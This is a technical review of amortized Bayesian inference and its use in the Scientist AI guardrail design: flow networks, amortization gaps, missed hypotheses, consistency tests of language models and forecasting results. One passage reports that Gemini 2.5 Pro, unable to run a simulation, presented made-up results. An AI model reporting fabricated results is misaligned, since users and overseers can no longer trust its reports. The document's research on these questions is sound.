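Physicists have found remedies for known faults. Detector noise drifts over months, so a network trained on last year's noise may fail on this year's. *Adapting to noise distribution shifts in flow-based gravitational-wave inference* (2022) trains a network on synthetic noise that resembles what the detectors may produce later. With this approach and a fairly simple simulator, the median efficiency on 37 real events was 36.8%. DINGO's developers also suggest adding simulated signals to real recorded noise, which would let a network learn features of the noise that nobody can write a formula for.

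ATLAS handles the problem by including the simulator's possible errors in the model. *An implementation of neural simulation-based inference for parameter estimation in ATLAS* (2024) adds parameters for known uncertainties, such as those in the detector's response, and fits them to the data along with the quantity being measured. The paper explains that a poorly trained network can make the measurement wrong, whereas in the older method it only made the measurement less sensitive. ATLAS therefore averages an ensemble of networks and tests it on simulated data with known answers.

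Importance sampling flags data that don't fit the simulator, but a low efficiency doesn't show whether the problem lies in the network, the simulator or the likelihood formula. Kofler and colleagues report that the 2022 study of 42 mergers had a mistake in its likelihood, which probably lowered its efficiencies. Even a correct network would have scored worse than it should have, because importance sampling compared its output with the wrong target.

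## Learned posterior samplers for text, and what they miss

Physicists' networks output numbers, such as masses and distances. The Explainer, a component of the 2026 Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues, would have to output explanations in sentences. There are far too many possible sentences to list, and nobody has a simulator that produces the world's text from known explanations. Researchers have therefore turned to generative flow networks, which need only a way to score a finished explanation.

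### Generating objects in proportion to a reward

Emmanuel Bengio, Jain, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2021) introduced generative flow networks in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* and used them to design molecules. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the sequence of actions with the highest reward, so it tends to propose the same few molecules repeatedly. Chemists want variety because the reward is only a rough guide to what will work in a laboratory. A generative flow network aims to produce each molecule with probability proportional to its reward, so a molecule with a reward of 3 should appear three times as often as one with a reward of 1.

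The name comes from a comparison with water pipes. Water enters at one source and runs through branching pipes. Each junction is a partly built molecule, each pipe adds a piece, and the outflow at each exit equals the reward of a finished molecule. If the flow into every junction equals the flow out, and a builder picks each next piece in proportion to the flow through its pipe, the builder will finish each molecule with probability proportional to its reward. Pipes can merge because the builder can assemble the same molecule in different orders. A method that treated each order as a separate molecule would produce a molecule with ten assembly orders ten times too often.

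The original training method compared the flows junction by junction, so corrections spread slowly from the end of a long construction to its beginning. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, replaced it with one condition on a whole path from the empty start $s_0$ to the finished object $s_n=x$:

$$Z\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_F(s_t\mid s_{t-1})=R(x)\prod_{t=1}^{n}P_B(s_{t-1}\mid s_t)$$

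$R(x)$ is the reward and $Z$ is the sum of all rewards. $P_F$ is the probability of each building step, and $P_B$ is the probability of each step when taking the object apart. A sentence written from left to right can be taken apart in only one way, so every $P_B$ is 1. The product of the $P_F$ terms is then $q(x)$, the probability that the network writes $x$, and the condition becomes $Z\,q(x)=R(x)$. Training lowers the squared logarithm of the ratio of the two sides.

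To sample from a posterior, researchers set the reward of an explanation to its prior probability times its likelihood. $Z$ is then $p(D)$, the denominator in Bayes' rule, which the network can estimate as it trains. In the earlier example, suppose explanations A and B have rewards of 0.006 and 0.004. Their total is 0.01, so the condition holds for both only if the network writes A 60% of the time and B 40%.

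Whitammer and colleagues proved that a network with zero loss on every possible path samples exactly in proportion to the reward. In one experiment, they generated short proteins that might kill microbes. The best 100 had an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.75 to 0.80 for the other methods. They also differed from one another by an average of 18 edits, compared with 7 to 13 for the other methods.

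### A posterior over reasoning chains

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, brought the method to text. One of their examples is a story that begins with a hungry cat and ends with a sleepy cat that is no longer hungry. The task is to fill in the middle, perhaps with a sentence about eating a mouse. A language model writes from left to right, so it can easily continue the beginning but can't directly sample a middle that fits both ends. It can, however, score any complete story. The posterior over middles is

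$$p(\text{middle}\mid\text{start},\text{end})=\frac{p(\text{start},\text{middle},\text{end})}{\sum_{\text{middle}'}p(\text{start},\text{middle}',\text{end})}$$

The sum runs over every possible middle, so nobody can compute it. Hu and colleagues used the numerator as the reward and trained a copy of the language model with low-rank adapters, using an objective closely related to trajectory balance. They treated reasoning the same way, with a question as the start, a chain of reasoning as the middle and an answer as the end.

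In their simplest test, they asked GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, for a random whole number up to 100, so the correct distribution was known to be uniform. The model's answers were far from uniform, with a divergence of 3.37. PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, taught the model to give valid numbers but left them badly skewed, since every valid number earned the same reward. Flow network training cut the divergence to 0.0001.

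They then had GPT-J classify sentences about films as fact or opinion. The model wrote ten reasons for each sentence, and the majority vote decided the label. With 20 labeled examples, it was 81.1% accurate, compared with 69.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. With 50 examples, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly ahead, at 89.7% to 87.7%. The largest gains came on addition and subtraction problems, which the model solved with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time. The training problems had three or four numbers.

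| Method | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked examples in the prompt | 35.5% | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| Flow network training | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |

PPO found text that GPT-J scored highly but that didn't use the calculator correctly. The flow network spread probability over many chains, which made it less dependent on such flaws in the reward.

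These results are promising, but only the random-number test checked the samples against a known distribution. The others measured output quality, which can improve without the samples matching the posterior. The target distribution also came from GPT-J's probabilities, so even a perfect sampler would reproduce any errors in them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, so it doesn't fix miscalibration.

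### From 6 billion weights to 235 billion

Later researchers made the training faster and applied it to more tasks. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) samples reasons for answers to questions about images, and *GFlowPO* (2026) uses a flow network to write better prompts. In *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues had some chips write answers continuously while another trained the model on the stored results. On school math problems, this trained a 1-billion-weight model nearly 50 times as fast as the only competing method with similar accuracy.

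*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research, uses the largest models so far. It aims to fix *FlowRL* (2025), which applied trajectory balance to math and programming. *FlowRL* trained a small extra network to estimate $Z$ for each question. When Liu and colleagues replaced that estimate with random noise, average accuracy rose from 35.6% to 36.2%. The extra network also made training unstable, with enormous updates at 55 of 421 steps. Liu and colleagues dropped the network and estimated $Z$ from the group of answers the model had just written, much as Bartoldson and colleagues had done. A 14-billion-weight model then reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, 144 points above *FlowRL*. The method also worked on math with a model of 235 billion weights.

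Flow network training therefore went from models with 6 billion weights to models with 235 billion in less than three years, while the Bayesian adapters described earlier had reached 14 billion by mid-2026. This is good evidence that the training method scales, but weaker evidence that large models can sample a posterior, because the reward was for a correct answer or a passed test and the benchmarks measured how often the model succeeded.

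When a model trains on answers it has just written, an error in $Z$ pushes the probability of every answer in the same direction. Probabilities must add up to one, so the pushes cancel on average. Accuracy can therefore improve even if the estimate of $Z$ is meaningless, which explains the result with random noise. Liu and colleagues also point out that their proof identifies the right stopping point for training but doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

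### The amortization gap

Even a well-trained sampler makes two kinds of error, which Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured separately. A variational autoencoder generates images from short hidden codes. A second network, the encoder, looks at an image and outputs a distribution $q$ over the codes that could have produced it. Let $p$ be the true posterior for one image and $q^*$ the best approximation to it that the chosen family of distributions contains. The total error is then

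$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

The approximation gap comes from the limited family of distributions. If the posterior has two peaks and the family contains only bell curves, none of them will fit. The amortization gap comes from using one network for every image. Even when the family contains a good fit for a particular image, the encoder may output a worse one.

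To find $q^*$, Cremer and colleagues fitted a separate distribution to each of up to 1,000 training images, once using a family of independent bell curves and once using a much more flexible family.

| Images | Family | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Bell curves | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Handwritten digits | Flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | Bell curves | 3.06 | 4.22 |
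| Clothing | Flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 photographs | Bell curves | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Simplified CIFAR-10 photographs | Flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the harder images, the flexible family nearly closed the approximation gap, but the amortization gap stayed large. When the approximation used bell curves, a larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on the clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09. But larger encoders also overfitted, so they did worse on new images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder so that it generalizes better.

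These were small networks from 2018, so the figures are weak evidence about the size of the gap in a modern language model, but the distinction between the two sources of error still applies. A large language model can represent a huge variety of distributions over sentences, so the limited family is probably a minor problem for Scientist AI. Most of the error would come from amortization, and the results on photographs suggest that this error can grow quickly as problems get harder.

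### How a sampler can miss half of the posterior

For a guardrail, the total error matters less than what the sampler leaves out. Suppose the data leave two hypotheses, each with a posterior probability of 0.5. Under the first, an action does harm with probability 0.9, and under the second, with probability 0.01. The correct forecast is

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.01=0.455$$

A sampler that has found only the second hypothesis gives a forecast of 0.01, and the guardrail allows the action.

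How bad this looks depends on the direction in which one measures the divergence. Variational methods minimize the reverse divergence, which averages over the sampler's own outputs. All of those outputs are the second hypothesis, so the result is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=1\times\ln\frac{1}{0.5}=\ln 2\approx0.69$$

That is less than a third of the smallest total error that Cremer and colleagues measured. Leaving out a less probable hypothesis adds even less to the divergence. If the dangerous hypothesis had a posterior probability of 0.1, omitting it would add only 0.11, but the forecast would still be 0.01 when it should be 0.099.

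In practice, the developers wouldn't see the 0.69 either, because computing it requires $p(D)$. Trajectory balance also fails to reveal the problem when the sampler trains only on its own outputs. The second hypothesis has a reward of $0.5\,p(D)$, and the sampler writes it every time, so $q=1$. The estimate of $Z$ settles at $0.5\,p(D)$, so $Zq$ equals the reward and the loss is exactly zero. The only sign of the error is that $Z$ is half its true value, which nobody knows. Importance sampling wouldn't help either, because it checks only the hypotheses that the sampler proposes.

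A real language model gives every sentence some probability, however small, so it will eventually write the dangerous hypothesis. But if it does so only once in a million tries, training may end long before then. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that the usual kind of reinforcement learning minimizes the reverse divergence and can lose variety in this way. Trajectory balance also amounts to minimizing the reverse divergence when a model trains on its own fresh outputs. *PowerFlow* (2026) explicitly presents its training of language models as a reverse-divergence problem.

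Simulated training pairs don't have this blind spot, because the hypotheses come from the prior instead of the sampler. Half of the simulated datasets that look like the real one come from the dangerous hypothesis. If the sampler gives it a probability of one in a million, each of those cases adds $\ln(1{,}000{,}000)$, or 13.8, to the loss. This method minimizes the forward divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\approx0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.000001}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{1}\approx6.2$$

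The forward divergence is nine times as large as the reverse one and grows without limit as the sampler's probability for the dangerous hypothesis approaches zero. TabPFN and DINGO train on simulated data, so they are somewhat less likely to miss an explanation that their simulators produce reasonably often.

### Amortized point estimates often predict better

Covering every mode (each separate region of high posterior probability) doesn't always improve predictions. Mittal, Bengio and colleagues (*In-Context Parametric Inference*, 2025) trained networks to read a dataset and output the parameters of a small model, such as a linear regression or a neural network with one or two hidden layers. Some networks output a single best setting of the parameters, and others output a distribution over settings. Across 88 tasks, the single settings performed better more often, even though the prior and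 the likelihood were correct, which should favor the Bayesian approach.

The table compares the better of two kinds of point estimate with the best of nine kinds of posterior. The last column shows the researchers' results from running slow sampling separately on each dataset.

| Model to infer | Measure | Amortized point estimate | Amortized posterior | Slow sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, 100 inputs | Squared error | 28.1 | 22.9 | 14.5 |
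| Linear classifier, 100 inputs | Accuracy | 73.4% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Two-layer network, 2 inputs | Accuracy | 93.9% | 79.7% | 94.0% |
| Two-layer network, 25 inputs | Accuracy | 61.7% | 53.0% | 63.6% |

For the two-layer networks, slow sampling matched or beat the point estimates, so the problem was that the amortized networks had learned the posterior poorly, not that averaging over it doesn't help. Mittal and colleagues suspect this is partly because such posteriors have a huge number of equivalent modes. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves a network's predictions unchanged. A layer with 10 units has $10!$ orderings, or about 3.6 million, and an amortized posterior has to cover all of them, while a point estimate needs only one.

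This also explains why training on simulated pairs did worse on one classification task with a small neural network. Bell curves trained that way were 64.9% accurate, while those trained on the reverse divergence were 78.5% accurate. If all the modes make the same predictions, finding one is enough, and trying to cover the rest wastes effort. In the guardrail example, the two hypotheses make very different predictions, so a method that finds only one of them fails.

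Explanations in language would have fewer redundant versions than neural network weights, but they would still have some, because people can phrase the same explanation in many ways. A sampler could use much of its capacity on paraphrases. Mittal and colleagues' results are therefore a warning for Scientist AI, especially since Yoshua Bengio is a co-author, but they don't show that a point estimate would be safer, because a rare harmful case barely affects average accuracy. The results were also less one-sided on real tabular data that differed from the training simulations, where the best posterior method beat the best point estimate in three of four groups of tasks.

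### Finding the missing explanation

Without a simulator of the world, developers need other ways to find missing explanations. One is off-policy training, in which the sampler learns from text other than its own latest output. Trajectory balance allows this because its condition must hold for every sentence, whoever wrote it. In the guardrail example, adding the dangerous hypothesis to the training data raises the loss from zero to $13.8^2$, or about 191, because the hypothesis's reward is $0.5\,p(D)$ and $Z\,q$ is a million times smaller. Training then quickly raises the hypothesis's probability. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues proved that training can use any source of examples that covers everything the ideal sampler would produce.

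Whitammer and colleagues tested mode coverage directly by hiding 60 target patterns among strings of 120 bits and counting how many each method came close to. Trajectory balance found more targets than the older flow network objective and the reinforcement learning methods, and found them faster. But the reward rose gradually as a string got closer to a target, which guided the search. A sampler may have no such guidance when it is partway through writing an explanation of an unfamiliar danger.

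Hu and colleagues mixed the sampler's new outputs with stored older ones. In the arithmetic test, they also started the store with 50 worked solutions. A guardrail's developers could similarly add explanations of known dangers, but this doesn't help with dangers nobody has thought of. Relying too heavily on old text can also hurt. When Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model to summarize posts, a judge model preferred its summaries 67% of the time if 40% of the training draws favored recent outputs, 82% if half did, and 80% if 60% did, so the preference rate didn't rise steadily.

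Tempering is a simpler way to explore. It flattens the sampler's distribution during training so that improbable text appears more often. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales, so if the sampler normally writes the dangerous hypothesis once in a million tries, it would now write it about once in a thousand. A temperature of 4 raises the rate to about 3%. Whitammer's and Hu's teams both combined tempered samples with other techniques, so their results don't show how much tempering contributed. Tempering also makes every other improbable sentence more common, and most of those are nonsense.

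*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes another approach, which treats the network's answer as a first guess and refines it for each query. This is aimed at the amortization gap. In Cremer and colleagues' test on photographs, fitting each image separately removed 37 of the 52 units of error for the bell curves. The refinement gives up some of the speed that makes amortized inference attractive.

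*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) applies this kind of search to hypotheses written in plain language. The system keeps a group of hypotheses and prompts a language model to revise each one based on its mistakes. It always accepts a revision that fits a batch of data better and usually rejects one that fits much worse. This rule raised accuracy by 22 percentage points on a task where the system had to discover that a label depended on whether a number's digits had an even sum. A person can also read the surviving hypotheses and see which ones the data ruled out.

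The method is only loosely Bayesian, because the accept-or-reject rule leaves out the prior. The language model can propose hypotheses but can't easily give the total probability of one. If two hypotheses fit equally well, as A and B do, their weights depend on how often the model proposes them. Deep ensembles have the same weakness. Refinement can also get stuck. The harmless hypothesis in the guardrail example already fits the data as well as the dangerous one, so small revisions would mostly make it worse, and the system would reject them.

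The last remedy is to draw many more hypotheses for each question, which takes more computation. This works much better if the system also weights them by how well they fit the data. On the digit task, Zhang and colleagues found that an unweighted vote among five runs was 67.2% accurate on average, because wrong rules got more votes than the right one. The weighted version of their method was 100% accurate in every run.

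Suppose a sampler generates the dangerous hypothesis 1% of the time when the correct rate is 50%. If the hypothesis appears once in 100 draws, importance weighting restores the forecast to 0.455, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't appear at all. If the sampler generates it only once in a million draws, 100 draws will include it for about one question in 10,000.

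## Whether ordinary language-model training is already Bayesian

The methods described so far add something to ordinary training to bring it closer to Bayes' rule. If ordinary training on enough text already approximates Bayesian prediction, the slow progress of Bayesian deep learning would matter much less, because the leading language models would already have its main benefit.

### The single-pass argument

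According to Fortuin and colleagues, Laurence Aitchison argued at the 2024 Dagstuhl seminar that ordinary maximum-likelihood training is equivalent to Bayesian model averaging as long as the network sees each training example only once. Aitchison also works on Bayesian adapters, so this criticism came from within the field.

The argument rests on the absence of overfitting. In a single pass, every passage is new to the network when it makes its prediction, so the training loss measures how well it predicts unseen text. Memorizing earlier answers doesn't help, and the best possible prediction turns out to be a Bayesian average. Suppose every document has a hidden source $\theta$, such as its subject and author. Write $c$ for the text so far and $y$ for what comes next. The average log loss on new documents is lowest when the network outputs

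$$q(y\mid c)=\int p(y\mid c,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid c)\,d\theta$$

The same result underlies TabPFN, which trains on synthetic tables instead of real documents. For a language model, the prior is the mix of sources in the training text.

The argument fails when training data are repeated. Suppose 100 documents begin with the same text and 62 of them continue with "yes." On the first pass, the network can do no better than forecast "yes" with probability 0.62, for an average loss of 0.66. After several passes, a large network can memorize all 100 endings and bring the training loss close to zero. It may then give new documents forecasts near 0 or 1, which are far too confident. Developers who run short of text and reuse it will face this problem, as do those who fine-tune on small datasets. Aitchison suggested that Bayesian methods are easier to apply in fine-tuning, where the Bayesian adapters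 improved calibration.

As with TabPFN, the network must also be able to represent the best prediction, and training must find it. The argument covers only pretraining, but developers later change their models with reinforcement learning.

A more serious limit is that the network averages over sources of a document, not over theories of the world. If two theories agree about every document ever written and disagree only about a situation that no document describes, a network that follows either theory has the same training loss as one that averages them. Training therefore doesn't push the network toward the average, even though a guardrail would need the average in that situation.

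### Learning from a prompt as inference

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, without changes to their weights. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains this with the formula above. When a prompt lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was," GPT-3 answers "Polish." According to the paper, the model infers the hidden concept that the examples share, which here is the way biographies give a nationality after a name.

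The examples quickly single out one concept. Let $\theta^*$ be the right concept, $\theta$ a rival and $n$ the number of examples. Then

$$\frac{p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\theta^*\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r(\theta)}$$

where $r(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood of an example under the rival minus that under the right concept. If each example is five times as probable under the right concept and the two start out equal, four examples favor it by 625 to 1.

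However, prompts are unnatural text, since a biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi." Xie and colleagues proved that the model still finds the right concept if each example provides more information about the concept than is lost to the odd format. The proof assumes that documents come from a mixture of simple statistical processes, that the model has learned the mixture perfectly and that the right concept is in it. Small networks trained on artificial text of this kind learned from prompts, and their accuracy depended on the order of the examples, as it does in real language models.

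Ortega, Wang and colleagues had already given a general version in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019). They showed that training on log loss across many tasks turns Bayesian inference into curve fitting, because the examples that follow a given history are draws from the posterior predictive distribution. They call the assumption that training reaches the optimum "very strong." They also warn that networks can learn such strategies spontaneously, in which case developers can't easily control what the networks learn.

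The best evidence that transformers can reach the optimum comes from tasks with known answers. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a transformer with 2.7 million weights to work out a secret pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The pairs already shown rule out some answers, and the rest are equally likely. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible pairings and the training set had only 100,000, so memorizing them would not help. The divergence from the exact posterior predictive was 0.0008 on this task and 0.0001 on a second, tracking a hidden state that changes over time. Agarwal and colleagues state that they have not shown a posterior over weights, and that their result covers ruling out and tracking hypotheses, not Bayesian inference in general.

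### Do language models pass consistency tests?

Nobody knows the exact posterior for ordinary text, so researchers test language models for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have. One is the martingale property, the subject of the earlier test in which a prior-fitted network received data generated from its own forecasts. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the real observations and let the model invent the next $k-1$. On average over many inventions, its forecast must stay the same:

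$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(z\mid z_{1:n+k-1})\big]=p(z\mid z_{1:n})$$

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, applied the test to models including Llama 2, GPT-3 and GPT-4. In one experiment they gave each model 50 coin flips and had it continue the sequence. Most models passed when they added 25 flips, though GPT-4 often failed, and failures were more common when they added 100. With draws from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records. A company that used such a model to fill in missing patients in a clinical trial could get a different answer depending on which patient it filled in first.

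The failures over long sequences are weaker evidence than they look, because small errors accumulate. A model that errs on 1% of steps has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. The largest GPT-3 also did better on coin flips than the later GPT models, and Falck and colleagues suggest that the later models' training to follow instructions may be why. That would fit Aitchison's claim, which was only about pretraining.

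In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object that these tasks are artificial. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same common-sense question many times in a row and recorded its probabilities at each step. The probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Starting the model with five of its own independent answers removed most of the drift. But a model that merely copied the frequencies of its earlier answers would also settle. And most users see only the first answer, which comes before the drift has ended.

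The order of the evidence also matters. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) finds Bayesian behavior only on average over different orderings of the same evidence. Averaging predictions over several orderings might help, much as TabPFN averages over reshuffled columns, but it multiplies the computation.

The strongest recent results depend on letting the model reason before it answers. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior and the exact probabilities of every result, then asked for the posterior. Without reasoning, all five models ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, the newer models came very close to the exact posterior.

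In a harder version, the posterior had no formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a simulation but had no way to run one and reported made-up results. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the exact Bayesian.

This shows that language models can carry out Bayesian inference as an explicit calculation. It is little evidence that their immediate predictions are Bayesian, since those were poor. The prompt also supplied the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihood, which Scientist AI would have to learn. Fine-tuning can make a model's updates more Bayesian, but the title of *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) suggests that the model's initial beliefs still limit how Bayesian it can become.

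Filbry and colleagues also found that models contradict themselves across conversations. A model might give a film a 30% chance of a review score of at least 95 but only a 25% chance of at least 90, which is impossible. When the researchers asked related questions in separate chats, such contradictions appeared in over half of the cases for nearly every model and type of contradiction. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4, a smaller open model. A guardrail that checks each action in a fresh conversation would be exposed to the higher rate.

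*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) measures the harm from inconsistency by how much money a bettor could take from the model. If a model's forecast is 0.62 but its average forecast after the next observation will be 0.72, the two differ by $d=0.10$, and someone who bets against the model can take a guaranteed share of its money of up to $d/(1+d)$, or about 9%. When Reason and colleagues used approximate Bayesian models to choose which data to collect, formulas that should have agreed often led to different choices. How much those disagreements hurt the results depended mainly on how accurate the model was. Reason and colleagues call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict" because coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy.

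### Forecasting real events

The Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, tests accuracy directly. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 cup. Robert de Neufville reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that bots held first, fourth and fifth place in the summer 2026 cup on August 20. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

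Metaculus also compares a team of its ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the professionals' lead in each season.

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
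| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individuals are still human. Averaging helps the bots only if the ones being averaged are good. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

On a separate benchmark, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result. Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from 2024. Some of the benchmark's questions come with a market price. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that none of the 527 forecasters tested, human or machine, demonstrably beat that price. A model could therefore do well on those questions by copying it.

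Even with these reservations, the results show that a system can give well-calibrated, informative probabilities about the world without an explicit posterior over weights or hypotheses. Metaculus's scoring heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so a badly overconfident system could not have done about as well as professionals. This weakens the commercial case for Bayesian deep learning, since better forecasts were one of its main selling points.

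The results say less about whether pretraining is the reason, because web searches, reasoning and later training could all account for the gains.

Contest scores also provide almost no information about rare dangers. The earlier sampler missed a dangerous hypothesis and forecast harm at 0.01 instead of 0.099, which lowers its expected log-likelihood on that question by 0.14. If one question in 1,000 is like this, the average score falls by 0.00014, which is too small to detect in any contest. Contest questions also have answers that become public, usually within months, so developers can find and correct mistakes. Developers of a guardrail may get no such feedback before a serious accident.

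### Predicting text and predicting truth

Yoshua Bengio's objection to language models would apply even if they were perfectly Bayesian. He told 80,000 Hours that an ordinary language model can only be asked how a person would respond, and that a person's response may be deceptive. If 80% of the texts that answer some question give the same wrong answer, a perfect predictor of text gives that answer a probability of 80%, and better inference only brings a model closer to 80%. Asking the model to write as a careful scientist may improve the answer, but the model is still predicting what such a person would say. Scientist AI would instead separate the claims people make from the facts that might explain them.

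One reply is that a model has to represent the truth to predict text well, because facts explain much of what people write. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues looked for this representation by searching for an internal signal that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Answers read from the signal they found were more accurate on average than the models' own output, and stayed accurate when a prompt pushed the models toward wrong answers. Hadas Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2025), found cases in which a model's internal activity encoded the right answer while its output was consistently wrong.

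So the models contain some information about truth, but it is hard to extract reliably. The probabilities most people would give a statement and its negation can also add up to one, so Burns's test alone can't distinguish truth from popular opinion. Orgad and colleagues found that detectors trained on one set of questions often failed on others, which suggests that there is no single truth signal.

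Forecasting results don't settle the dispute yet. A model could tie with the best human forecasters either by imitating them perfectly or by estimating the truth about as well as they do. A large and lasting lead over every human forecaster would be harder to explain as imitation.

Scientist AI doesn't fully avoid the problem either. It would have to state its explanations in words and use them in its predictions, which should reveal more of what it has learned. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network could still hold beliefs that never appear in those explanations.

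## The Scientist AI predictor: design, progress and schedule

LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is developing Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues describe its central component, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, published in July 2026. The Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. The paper consists mostly of definitions, requirements and proofs and leaves most of the engineering for later.

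### Separating "someone claimed X" from "X is true"

The Predictor would learn from the same raw text as a language model, but an automated step called contextualization first turns nearly every sentence into a record that someone said it, with the source and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data would contain the statement that the Society made this claim in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

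Bengio and colleagues reserve a second form for statements about the world. It covers direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs, proven theorems, and hypotheses that may or may not be true. The network is trained on both forms from the start, so users can later ask about the world by writing their questions in the second form.

There are few verified facts about psychology or politics, so the design adds a rule for claims that nobody can check. When someone in the data claims X, "X is true" must be one of the candidate explanations for why they said it. The network must then assign X a probability, which training adjusts according to how well X being true helps explain what people said.

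Suppose X is a popular belief with even odds of being true, and ten sources assert it independently. Each would do so with probability 0.9 if X were true and 0.8 if it were false. Together, the ten assertions multiply the odds in favor of X by $(0.9/0.8)^{10}$, or about 3.2, which raises its probability to 76%. A careful measurement whose result is 100 times as probable if X is false as if it is true then lowers that to 3%. A system that updates this way would still assign a probability of about 80% to the next source asserting X, so it can predict that people will repeat a claim while assigning the claim itself a low probability.

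The verified facts mainly teach the network the form in which people will query it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the truth of a theorem hardly matters for questions about psychology, but that the network needs such examples to learn this form. Engineers would choose the form for each data source as a whole, without checking individual statements.

A form learned from theorems and program outputs may not keep its meaning in statements about politics. Bengio and colleagues expect that it will, because a single fact can explain what many people say in many languages and so compresses the data efficiently. They treat this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the Predictor gives a statement and its translation the same probability.

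### How the Predictor and the Explainer work together

The Predictor, written $Q$, can answer a question $y$ in context $x$ with one pass through its network. For harder questions, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for the situation. The Predictor estimates how probable those statements are, and the system averages over the possibilities:

$$\text{forecast}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}Q(y\mid x,z_k)$$

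Each $z_k$ is a set of proposed statements marked true or false at random, with probabilities given by the Predictor. In the earlier example, the Explainer might propose "explanation A is right," to which the Predictor gives a probability of 0.6. The forecast is then 0.9 in about 60% of the draws and 0.2 in the rest, for an average of about 0.62. The user can read the proposed statements to see what the forecast depends on.

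The samplers described earlier produce complete explanations and can leave some out. This design is less vulnerable to that problem because a statement and its negation together cover every possibility. If the Predictor were exact, the average would be the same whichever statements the Explainer proposed. But the Predictor won't be exact, so if the Explainer never proposes the dangerous explanation, the forecast relies on the network's quick estimate, which the averaging was supposed to improve.

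### Training that ignores consequences

In training, developers score the Predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of past data. They are not allowed to reward it for what happens after someone uses its answers, or to choose between saved versions on that basis. They can add later observations to the dataset for a new training run, and they can train the Predictor to forecast the effects of actions, including the publication of its own answers.

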